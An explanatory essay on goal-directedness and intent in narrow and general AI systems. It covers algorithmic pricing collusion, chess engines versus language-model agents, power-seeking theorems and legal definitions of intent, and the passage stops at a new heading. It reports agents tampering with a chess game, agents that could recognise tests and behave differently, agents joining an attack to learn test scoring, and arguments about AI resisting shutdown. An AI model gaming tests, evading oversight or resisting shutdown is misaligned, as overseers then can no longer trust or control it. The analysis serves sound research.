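The best-known experiment comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They simulated two companies that sell similar products and leave pricing to separate Q-learning programs. In every period, both programs choose a price at the same moment. The share of potential customers who then buy from seller 1 is

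exp((2 − p₁) / 0.25) / [ exp((2 − p₁) / 0.25) + exp((2 − p₂) / 0.25) + 1 ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and the 1 represents customers who buy nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make. At the *competitive price*, about 1.47, neither seller can earn more in that period by changing its price alone. The *monopoly price*, about 1.93, gives the two sellers the highest total profit. The formula gives these profits per 100 potential customers:

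| Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| 1.93 | 1.93 | 34 | 34 |
| 1.65 | 1.93 | 41 | 19 |

Both sellers earn more profit at the monopoly price than at the competitive price, but either could temporarily earn even more by undercutting the other.

The programs choose from 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each program remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states, and its table holds 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates. It has no model of demand or of its rival. It picks prices at random at first, then does so less and less often. A session ends when neither program has changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 periods.

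### Why a seller might not undercut

Rounder numbers make the logic easier to follow. Suppose that high prices earn each seller 10 per period. A seller that undercuts earns 15 once, but its rival then cuts prices too, which leaves it with 5 in every later period. With a discount factor of γ, the two choices are worth

keeping the price high: 10 + 10γ + 10γ² + … = 10 / (1 − γ)

undercutting: 15 + 5γ + 5γ² + … = 15 + 5γ / (1 − γ)

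Multiplying both by (1 − γ) shows that keeping the price high is at least as good as undercutting if 10 ≥ 15 − 10γ, or γ ≥ 0.5. At γ = 0.95, the value in the main experiment, keeping the price high is worth 200 and undercutting is worth 110. At γ = 0.3, undercutting is worth more, at 17.1 compared with 14.3.

The punishment doesn't have to last forever. If the rival goes back to the high price after five periods, the minimum γ rises only to about 0.51. But if the rival never reacts, undercutting is profitable at any γ. A program that can't remember past prices can't punish a rival for undercutting, so two such programs should end up competing.

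### What the programs learned

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0% (competitive) to 100% (monopoly). In their main experiment, the average over 1,000 sessions was 85%. It stayed between 70% and 90% when they varied the learning rate and how quickly the programs stopped making random choices. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one of two trained programs to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in the next period, and then both prices gradually went back up, usually within five to seven periods. In sessions where both had settled on a price of 1.78, for example, the rival cut its price to about 1.54. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the long-run profit of the program that made it.

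Prices were also much lower where punishment couldn't work. Programs without memory earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. Programs with memory but a γ of 0.35 reached 16%, and most of that could be due to the grid, which doesn't contain the exact competitive price. (Below 0.35, profits rose a little again, which the theory doesn't predict. The researchers suspect that changing γ also changed how fast the programs learned.)

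### Punishment, or a price cut that nobody tries?

Critics suspect the programs kept prices high because they hadn't explored enough. Suppose a seller tries a low price a few times early on, while its rival is still choosing prices at random and often picks a low one too. The seller's table records earnings of 8 for the low price and 10 for the high one. Later the rival settles on a high price, and the low price would now earn 12. But by then the seller hardly ever experiments, so the 8 stays in its table and it keeps charging the high price.

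*Learning to Charge More* (2025), a theoretical study, derives conditions under which Q-learning sellers lock in high prices once they stop experimenting. It also describes a dispute over what causes the apparent collusion. Abada and Lambin attribute it to imperfect exploration. Calvano and colleagues replied in 2023 by distinguishing genuine collusion, which punishment sustains, from spurious collusion, in which the programs fail to find a profitable price cut. They classed their own result as genuine because of how the programs responded to forced price cuts and because of the effect of the discount factor.

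In spurious collusion, each program does worse on its own objective than it could, but both companies make more money than if both programs had learned properly. The companies therefore have little reason to look for the error, and buyers pay the same high price whether or not the collusion is spurious.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) ran the most thorough check so far in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same simulated market, froze them, and got the same response to a forced price cut. Then they forced one program to *raise* its price. The rival still cut its own price in 960 pairs, and prices then returned as before. In 89% of pairs, every combination of prices eventually led back to the same prices, so the return of prices after a cut is weak evidence of why the rival responded as it did. Even pairs of untrained, random tables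 returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials.

Calvano and colleagues had observed much the same behaviour. In 92% of their sessions, prices returned from every possible starting point, which they took as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation after any disturbance. They also noted that after a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again, which would not be expected if the system were simply returning to its resting point. The two groups agree on most of what the programs do but interpret it differently.

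Two further tests favour the critics. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso put each program against a hand-written rival that keeps its price high until the program undercuts it, then charges the competitive price forever. Of the 2,048 programs, 77% undercut this rival within four periods and never regained high prices. The researchers also calculated the best strategy against each program with its learning switched off. A single-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as in the original study, but the best longer plan raised profits by 17.5% on average.

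No real seller could calculate that plan without knowing its rival's whole table, so high prices might well persist in practice. But if a profitable plan exists and the program hasn't found it, the threat of punishment isn't the only thing keeping the price up. It is uncertain how much the best plan would gain. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half their sessions, each program was playing a best response to the other. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this check covered only one-step changes. When they used the original, stricter stopping rule, the gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%, but they trained only five pairs this way.

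### The adaptation test

A frozen pricing table fails the adaptation test. It reacts to a rival's price cut, because the rival's last price is part of the state, but it reacts the same way whether or not the reaction still does any good.

The programs and their training together come closer to passing. Without memory, the programs cannot respond to a rival's price cut, and after retraining, their prices are nearly competitive. This is consistent with training having favoured punishment because it makes undercutting unprofitable. But removing the memory also shrinks each program's table from 3,375 entries to 15, so the programs explore every entry far more thoroughly, which alone might explain the lower prices.

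A cleaner experiment would keep each program's memory but replace its rival's last price with a random number, so that neither program could react to a price cut. If the retrained programs priced competitively, punishment would be the likely reason for the original high prices, whereas if prices stayed high, the likely reason would be poor exploration. The evidence so far shows that training directs these programs towards profit, but not that they punish each other to achieve it.

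### Slow learners and fast ones

At a typical setting, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle. German petrol stations change their prices about once an hour, and at that rate the training would take 97 years. Calvano and colleagues noted that profits begin to rise much earlier, and suggested that more advanced programs would learn faster.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested this with an actor-critic method that uses neural networks. When it learns something about one price, it also adjusts its estimates for similar prices, whereas Q-learning updates a single entry in its table. Some of the programs learned to keep prices high within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly price changes. But the results were weaker. Profits averaged about 30% of the way to the monopoly level, and punishment made a one-period price cut unprofitable in only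 36% of tests. In most other cases, the cut gained the seller no more than 1%. Another method in the study raised profits more than 80% of the way to the monopoly level in about 5,000 periods, or seven months, but it charged high prices whatever the rival did, which a smarter rival could exploit.

Companies could also train their programs in simulation before using them. This seems to help less with pricing than with chess, because each pair of programs settles on its own way of coordinating. When Calvano and colleagues gave their trained programs new partners, profits fell from 85% to about 20%, but the programs were still learning and recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso swapped partners with learning switched off, prices stayed close to the competitive level.

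Whether pricing programs collude also depends on which algorithm a company uses. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) points out that there is little evidence that companies widely use Q-learning to set prices, and that Q-learning doesn't collude when it explores randomly enough. According to *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025), programs also compete rather than collude when they explore low prices more than high ones. But *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that broad families of reasonable algorithms can reach high prices without threatening each other, so a company can't rule out harm by choosing a program that is unable to punish rivals for cutting prices.

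The original simulation also had both sellers change their prices at the same time, which is rare in real markets. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) let the two programs update at random times. Programs without memory, which in this version never stopped exploring, colluded when they updated together but not when they updated independently. Programs given only their rival's average price since their own last update colluded only if most updates coincided. Programs given the rival's current price colluded regardless of timing. The risk of collusion is therefore greatest where sellers can see each other's prices instantly.

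### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time, and drivers and competitors can look the prices up. Pricing software based on machine learning became widely available in Germany in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these price records for the first large study of what happens when competing sellers adopt such software.

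They didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they had to infer this from prices. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article with the same title. For each station, the team looked for the week in which its behaviour changed most sharply on each of four measures:

- how many times a day it changed its price;
- how fast it responded to competitors;
- how strongly it responded to the price of crude oil;
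- how strongly it responded to local weather.

They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was new.

Stations that adopt new software may differ from others in ways that affect profits, such as better management. The researchers therefore relied on differences in adoption between brands. If most of a brand's stations had adopted the software, head office had probably encouraged it, for reasons unrelated to conditions at any one station. They estimated that adoption raised a station's margin (the retail price minus the wholesale cost) by about 15%.

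Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor, which should also have gained if the cause were better demand forecasts rather than weaker competition. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and they rose by almost 40% compared with areas where none had. An earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues' *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2021), used a slightly different method and found no change for pairs of stations when only one adopted it. When both did, margins rose by 38% and pump prices by 4 cents a litre, or 2 euros on a 50-litre tank.

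The draft also contains the best evidence that the programs learned to keep prices high. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the programs. Stations in these pairs also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. This looks more like punishment than the programs' behaviour in the simulations, where they cut prices even when the rival had raised its own.

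Other explanations are possible. A programmer can write a one-line rule that matches every price cut, with no learning involved, and Shell's German stations had run a price-matching policy since 2015. Speed alone may also raise prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites work by Brown and MacKay which found that when only some sellers can change their prices faster, prices rise for everyone. It also cites a study by Musolff of repricing on Amazon that found patterns consistent with tacit collusion. The year's delay in Germany is harder to explain by speed or a fixed rule, though managers may also have needed time to learn how to use the software. The German study is strong evidence that software weakened competition, but it is weaker evidence that the programs taught themselves to do so. Nobody outside the companies has examined the programs, and the researchers say they know of no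 direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any firm involved.

### Software that pools rivals' data

Competing stations may also have bought the same product. Harrington (2024) writes that many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. Rivals that share a supplier don't necessarily share data, but if the supplier's program uses private information from all its customers, it can coordinate their prices directly. Economists call this a *hub-and-spoke* arrangement, with the supplier as the hub. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether neighbouring stations used the same program.

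Renters in the United States have accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, of letting landlords coordinate on higher rents. According to Clark and Ershov, plaintiffs had filed more than 20 lawsuits making this claim by June 2023. In a similar case, plaintiffs accused Las Vegas hotel operators of coordinating through a program called Rainmaker.

If such claims are true, the programs needn't have learned to collude, because people decided what data to collect and whose prices to set with it. By contrast, the sellers in the simulations shared only their public prices, and their makers did not program them to cooperate. The difference also matters legally, because competition authorities mostly look for an agreement, and there is none between programs that learn separately.

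An investigator with access to the software could test whether prices are high because it pools sellers' private data or because the programs learn to coordinate on their own. The test would cut off the private data and retrain each seller's program on public prices alone. If prices then fell and stayed down, the pooling had kept them high. If they fell but slowly rose again over the following months, the programs would be learning to coordinate through the market.

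## How narrow systems differ from general-purpose ones

Pricing programs can raise what drivers pay for petrol, but only by choosing prices. Much of the worry about AI with harmful goals concerns systems that can act in many other ways. Chess is a good task for comparing the two kinds because both a chess engine and a *language-model agent* can try to win a game. Such an agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the commands it writes, so it can open files, run programs and receive the results.

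### One game, two kinds of system

A chess engine can only output chess moves. When it plays White, it has 20 legal moves at the start of the game and usually more in later positions. A faster processor might help it win, but it cannot change the computer it runs on. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) describes a similar limit in DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. DQN could only output the actions available to a human player, such as pressing a joystick button.

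The language-model agent can make moves, but it can also run any command its account permits. It could download a strong engine and copy its moves, or edit the file that records the position. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some language-model agents told to win at chess had tampered with the game. The people who set up an agent decide how many such options it has. If its only tool is a function that accepts legal moves, it can do no more to the computer than an engine can, however much it knows about computers.

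The two systems also differ in what they model. The engine has the rules of chess and a way of estimating who is winning. The language model has learned from text about chess, operating systems, security and people, so it can often predict what will happen if it deletes a file. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can't be competent at a wide range of long tasks without a model of its environment. The proof considers an agent that accepts many different goals, each a sequence of steps, and comes close to the best possible success rate on all of them. Anyone who can give this agent enough goals can work out from its choices how the environment responds to actions.

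The proof relies on either-or goals. For instance, someone tells a robot to repair a machine or else fetch an engineer. If the robot goes for the engineer, its choice indicates that the repair is less likely to succeed. Many choices of this kind pin down the probabilities, with an error no larger than

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, n is the number of steps in the longest goals, and δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's success rate falls short of the best possible rate. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an agent competent only at immediate goals need not contain any information about these probabilities.

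The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent observes all of it, and that every state can be reached from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their environment. Neither result covers an ordinary chess engine, which has one goal and gets its model from programmers. But an agent that reliably completes many long tasks on a company's network must have an accurate model of how the network responds to its actions.

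Looking far ahead does not by itself make a system general-purpose. However deep an engine searches, it only considers moves up to the end of the game. It can't prepare on Monday for a game on Friday, whereas the agent could spend the week collecting the opponent's old games. Some narrow systems do optimise for events further ahead in real time. Kuaishou, for example, rewards its recommender when people return to the app sooner, but the recommender can still only show videos.

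During a game, a chess engine adapts only to its opponent's moves. If the connection to the board fails, it can't look for another. A language-model agent receives the error message as text and can try a different command, although its weights stay the same. If someone reverses the rules so that checkmate loses, a programmer has to edit the engine, whereas a user can tell the agent in one sentence. The agent may still play the reversed game badly, because being told a new goal doesn't give it the skill to reach it.

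*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a system can adapt well to a sufficiently wide range of changes only if it has learned what causes what in its environment. The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as classifying an image, so it applies to a spam filter but not to a chess program. A filter that has learned only which words usually accompany spam may fail when spammers change their wording.

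Finally, nothing in the engine's input distinguishes a test from a tournament. The engine has no representation of itself or of the programmer who may close it, so it can't behave well only while someone is watching. A language model's training text includes descriptions of AI systems, their developers and the tests that developers run. An agent that finds the chess program in a folder called "evaluation" could infer that it is in a test and act differently. Narrow systems can mislead an evaluator without any such knowledge, as the robot hand did by hovering in front of the camera, but only if training happens to reward that behaviour.

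METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a test of hacking skills, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. These attacks required access to a network, knowledge of other people's computers and the ability to try one approach after another. A pricing program has none of these, so the incidents are not evidence that it might break into a competitor's server. They would become relevant if its owner used a language-model agent to set prices instead.

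### Keeping pieces and staying switched on

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping options open. In one of the earliest examples, Omohundro (2009) claimed in *AGI-08 Talk* that a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself to other machines and steal resources unless its designers were very careful. He later argued more briefly, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), that a system whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on because it can't play when it is off.

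Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, replied in *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the positions and moves its programmers defined. The project accepted that the worry would apply to a program with a wider range of actions, such as a military drone that can identify and kill people. If someone taught that drone chess, it would not be surprising if it killed its opponent.

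Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the general idea into mathematics. They describe an environment as a set of states with possible moves between them, and leave open which states earn a reward. They define the *power* of a state s as

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s now, V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward an agent can get from s onwards, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay or move to one other state and remain there,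 the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

The main results of Turner and colleagues concern what most reward functions favour. In an invented endgame, move A leads to one final position, while move B keeps three others within reach, all equally far away. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 9, 5, 2 and 1 to the four positions. In 18 of them, the 9 goes to a position that B can reach, so B is the better move in three-quarters of cases. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for choices between separate parts of an environment. If the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, then for any list of rewards, at least as many ways of assigning them favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

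These results apply only to agents that act optimally in environments with a finite number of states. The conclusion that agents would avoid shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, and that shutdown is a state in the model that the agent can reach or avoid by its actions.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses Pac-Man as an example. A player caught by a ghost enters a permanent "game over" state, so most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, including ones that don't resemble the game's usual score. But the model includes only the game and not the console's power switch, so the result doesn't show that the player would have a reason to keep the console on.

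Chess is similar in that a player with more pieces can usually reach more positions, so keeping pieces helps with most goals on the board, though a good engine will give up its queen to force checkmate. No chess position represents the computer being switched off. The engine's moves might affect whether its owner keeps using it, since people abandon weak engines, but neither its model nor its reward connects its moves to its continued use.

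Omohundro's conclusion could hold for a chess program that modelled its own computer, had actions that affected it, and was rewarded for future games as well as the current one. Without these features, the program has nothing to gain from staying switched on. The Utrecht reply goes slightly too far in calling it impossible by definition for a chess program to act outside the game, because a learning program might stumble on a software fault that has effects elsewhere. It would learn to use the fault only if training rewarded the result, and its skill at chess would not help it work out what else the fault could do.

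### What the theorem implies for agents with more options

The theorem is relevant to an agent that can prevent its own shutdown, but it gives limited information because the option that brings more power isn't always the best choice. In an example from Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal only one-third of the time. This could happen if a slow route keeps three destinations open and a quick one leads to only two of them, because the slow route is then better only when the third destination is the best.

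Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that even if something would help an agent achieve its goals, the agent may not be willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that an agent would care so little about the consequences that it would accept humanity's disempowerment to gain power.

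He also questions what one can learn by counting options. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Dreamland would offer more options than anywhere else, so the theorem implies that most reward functions would favour going there. If agents would go there, designers would have an easy way to retire them. If they wouldn't, because the states in Dreamland are much alike, the number of states is a poor guide to whether agents would avoid ordinary shutdown.

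Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its own reward function, not on rearranged versions of it. An agent that gets its highest reward from shutdown will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its rewards would favour staying on. Turner and colleagues partly accept this. They point out that designers try to specify good rewards and don't choose them at random, but reply that rewards that avoid harmful power-seeking may still be hard to find.

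These objections weaken the step from "most reward functions" to "most agents that people will build". They weaken Omohundro's simpler argument less, because it starts from one particular goal and doesn't count reward functions. Whether a system with such a goal would resist being switched off depends on what else it has learned to value and whether it can affect the switch.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence, but proves that no suitable measure of power can rank every pair of options without information about the agent's goals. For example, whether a chess position with an extra rook is more useful than one with a safer king depends on what the player is trying to do. He thinks predictions based on instrumental convergence are more reliable for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute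 power. A chess engine has no such chance, so even this cautious version of the argument gives little reason to worry about it.

### Agents, tools and services

On Butlin's account, whether a system is an agent depends on how it learned, so a narrow system can be an agent and a general-purpose system need not be. An agent has learned to produce outputs because of what they make possible later. The game-playing system DQN is an agent because it learned to make moves that scored no points immediately but led to states where it could score. The image classifier AlexNet is not, because its training compared each label with the correct one, and its labels had no effect on which picture came next.

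This criterion often disagrees with the adaptation test.

| System | Agent, judging by how it learned? | Passes the adaptation test? |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier trained on labelled pictures | No | Not for later effects of its labels |
| Game player during reinforcement learning | Yes, increasingly as it learns | Yes, together with its training |
| The same player after training stops | Yes | Usually not |
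| Search program with hand-written rules | No | Yes, if someone gives it the new rules |
| Network trained to copy a reinforcement learner | No | Usually not |
| Bandit learner, such as Alexa's suggestion feature | Usually not | Yes, together with its training |

Butlin doesn't count the search program as an agent because it hasn't learned anything, or bandit learners because their choices don't change the situation they face next. The Sokoban network and Leela's network both show signs of look-ahead, but on his account only the Sokoban network would be an agent, because it learned by reinforcement while Leela's learned to imitate the results of a search.

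He applies the same reasoning to language models. A model that has only learned to predict the next word in existing text is not an agent, because its predictions had no effect on the text that followed during training. By his criterion, the model would become an agent if a company then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. The distinction helps explain a system's behaviour, but it is less useful for predicting damage, because a network that copies an agent perfectly produces outputs with the same effects.

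In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether advanced AI needs to be a single agent with its own goals, and proposes thinking of AI as a growing collection of services. GreaterWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a chess service might receive a position, compute for five seconds on one processor, return a move and store nothing. Its task would not include getting more hardware or running for longer. In a 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argued that even AI research consists of relatively narrow technical tasks that such systems could automate.

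Four years after his report, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that his model fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed in ways he hadn't anticipated. One weakness of the proposal is that people can connect services. If one service writes plans, another turns plans into commands and a third runs them, the three joined in a simple loop may behave like an agent. Limiting systems to bounded tasks also doesn't prevent the harms that narrow systems can already do. For example, a recommender returns one list in a fraction of a second, but its training may reward the effects of that list over the following weeks.

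In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern doubts that people will be content with systems that only give advice, arguing that these will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than systems that act and learn on their own. A chess program that needs a person to approve every move will lose on time in a fast game, and a trading program would have the same problem. Voice assistants have moved from answering questions to placing orders, which fits his argument. But pressure to let systems act without approval need not push them to do more kinds of task. Chess engines already choose their moves alone, and they became far stronger than any human without access to anything beyond the board.

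Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, expects capability itself to make AI systems behave as if they want things, though he makes no claim about inner feelings. A long project in the real world runs into unforeseen obstacles, so a system that can finish it must keep finding new ways to reach the same result. A chess engine already shows a little of this behaviour by reaching checkmate whatever its opponent does. Soares adds that the result a system pursues need not be the one its developers trained it for, and that a person who tries to shut it down may be another obstacle. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise predicts that AI systems will become more driven as training makes them more effective.

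Soares's argument fits the definition of goal-directed behaviour used here, since a system that finds a new route when the old one fails is choosing its actions for their effect. But the kinds of obstacle a system can overcome matter as much as the length of its task. A chess engine can overcome only chess moves, so a stronger engine is no better at evading its owner's control. Long-horizon training is not enough either, because if a company removes the videos that brought people back, a frozen recommender can't look for a new way to bring them back.

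### Recommenders built on language models

Engineers can change a system's actions, knowledge, time horizon, adaptability and self-representation separately, so a narrow system can gradually become more general. Companies are now rebuilding recommender systems on language models.

The smallest change to a recommender is to use a language model to describe the content. The language model might turn a video's transcript into a list of numbers, which an ordinary ranking model then uses along with clicks and viewing times. This gives the recommender better information about videos, but it remains a narrow system because its output is still a ranked list and its training can stay the same.

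A larger change is to have the language model choose the videos, based on the user's history and perhaps on written requests. Its output may still be only a list of videos, in which case it can't edit files or prevent the company from switching it off. But its training text contains a great deal about people, including what makes them anxious, lonely or angry. An ordinary recommender would have to learn from clicks that lonely people watch for longer at night. If the company also rewarded the language model for engagement over several weeks, it might need less trial and error than an ordinary recommender to find recommendations that changed users in profitable ways. This possibility is a reason to test such systems, but it isn't evidence that they change users in this way.

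The same knowledge could help users. Someone could write "no more videos about dieting", and the recommender could respond without weeks of clicks or retraining. If diet videos would bring more viewing time, whether it still followed the request would depend on what its developers had rewarded.

The boundary is hardest to draw when a recommender can also hold a conversation. An assistant in a shopping or video app might ask about a user's mood, remember the answer, write a message to bring her back the next day and place orders for her. It could affect her through arguments and promises as well as through its recommendations. Such an assistant is a general-purpose system doing a recommender's job, even if the company still calls it a recommender. If the company limited its output to a ranked list, its actions would be narrow again, but it would still have everything it had learned about people.

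## What would count as evidence of harmful intent

When a video app leaves someone anxious and still watching, people may say that the app wants this. The intent, if there is any, could belong to the *developer* who built the recommender, the *operator* who runs it, a *user* such as an uploader who makes alarming videos because they spread, or, in some sense, the *system* itself. Evidence that one of these intends the harm is often not evidence that the others do.

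### A harmful purpose that belonged to people

The engine software in Volkswagen's diesel cars is a clear case of code with a harmful purpose. It used signals such as speed, steering and air pressure to detect an official emissions test. It ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that American law allowed. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

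Researchers at West Virginia University measured the difference in 2014 by testing cars on the road, but their measurements couldn't show its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year before it admitted the deception in September 2015. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to conspiracy and other crimes in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties. It admitted that its staff had used the software because they couldn't design a diesel engine that would meet the American limits and still sell.

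The software behaved well only when it was being tested, but it had nothing to gain or lose from the result. The finished code would have kept checking for the test even if regulators had abolished it, while the engineers would have had no reason to write that check. By the adaptation test, the goal therefore belonged to the engineers.

Courts can look for a programmer's purpose even when a program does something that nobody expected. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes a dispute between the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine and the trading firm B2C2. B2C2's program used a preset price whenever it had no market data. A fault at Quoine cut off the data, and the program made trades at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled them, arguing that the traders on the other side had made a mistake that B2C2 knew or should have known about. In 2020, Singapore's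 Court of Appeal reasoned that the program always gave the same output for the same input, so what mattered was the programmer's state of mind when he wrote it, months earlier. Nobody proved that he had expected people to accept the price only by mistake, and Quoine lost.

This approach is harder to apply to a recommender that learned its behaviour from millions of clicks, because its programmers may never have chosen that behaviour.

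### Definitions of intent for algorithms

Ashton wrote definitions of intent, based mainly on English and American criminal law, that could apply to a learning system. A system *directly intends* a result if it could have acted differently, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and aimed at it.

Harmful intent requires the system itself to foresee the harm. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use an example from philosophy to show why. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

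Someone can intend a result that is unlikely or even impossible. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill, and someone who plants a fake bomb, believing it is real, still intends an explosion.

Direct intent covers means as well as ends. In an English case that Ashton cites, a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official. By the same reasoning, a recommender that foresaw users' anxiety and used it to increase viewing would directly intend the anxiety, even if anxiety wasn't part of its reward.

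*Oblique intent* concerns side effects. The standard example is a man who blows up his own plane for the insurance money. He has no wish to kill the passengers, but he knows that they'll almost certainly die if the bomb goes off. In England, this can be enough for murder. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, gives a formal version. Someone who intends one result obliquely intends a side effect if either of these probabilities, by his own estimate, is above a threshold C close to 1:

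P(side effect | action)

P(side effect | action, intended result happens)

Suppose the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The probability that the passengers die is then about 0.015, far below any reasonable threshold. The man still obliquely intends their deaths under the second formula, because it uses the probability that they die if he gets his explosion, which is 1.

One part of Ashton's definition of direct intent seems too broad. It can count a system as aiming at a result merely because the system foresaw that another available action was less likely to cause it. Ashton defends this by saying that courts infer aims from conduct in the same way, for instance when someone fires a loaded gun at another person's head. But the plane's owner could have left the bomb at home, which would have been safer for the passengers, so their deaths would be directly intended too. That would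 leave few cases for oblique intent to cover. Similarly, a recommender that foresaw a student's lost sleep would count as aiming at it whenever a duller video was available.

Ward and colleagues draw the line more sharply. An agent intends a result if guaranteeing the same result under some other action would make that other action at least as good. For an action a, an alternative a′ and a result o, the condition is

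E[U | a] ≤ E[U | a′, with o guaranteed]

where U is the agent's utility and E its expected value. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose that the garage is worth 4,000 to Bob and the insurance pays 10,000, so that the fire gains him 6,000. If the insurer would pay without a fire, leaving the garage alone would gain him 10,000, so he intended to get the money. If something else were certain to destroy the car, leaving the garage alone would still gain him nothing, so he didn't intend to destroy it. This is a definition of direct intent only, and Bob could still be guilty of harming Alice because he knew what would happen to her car.

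An agent may act for several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. For example, Alice might give to charity only because doing so helps people, impresses her friends and lowers her tax all at once. The full definition therefore allows an observer to guarantee several results together, but only the smallest set that makes the alternative as good as the action the agent chose.

Applying this definition directly requires knowing what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version, in which an observer guarantees a result and sees whether the agent changes its policy. They apply it to CoinRun, the platform game in which an agent learned to run to the end of the level. When researchers put the coin right in front of that agent, it kept running, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. In the same test, an agent trained with coins in many places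 no longer headed for the end, which is evidence that it had intended to get the coin.

The behavioural version matches the original only if the agent adapts optimally to every change. An experimenter can also change more than she means to. In one demonstration, the language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have alerted the model to what the text was, or shifted its priorities from being helpful to being harmless.

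Many narrow systems can't meet the requirement of foresight. A model-free recommender may estimate how long someone will watch without predicting anything about their mood. Ashton accepts that such systems may not explicitly predict results, but thinks they plan implicitly because estimates of future reward guide their choices. Implicit planning might be enough for an intention to increase viewing, but not for an intention to make people anxious, unless something in the system tracks their anxiety.

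### Investigating a recommender that makes people anxious

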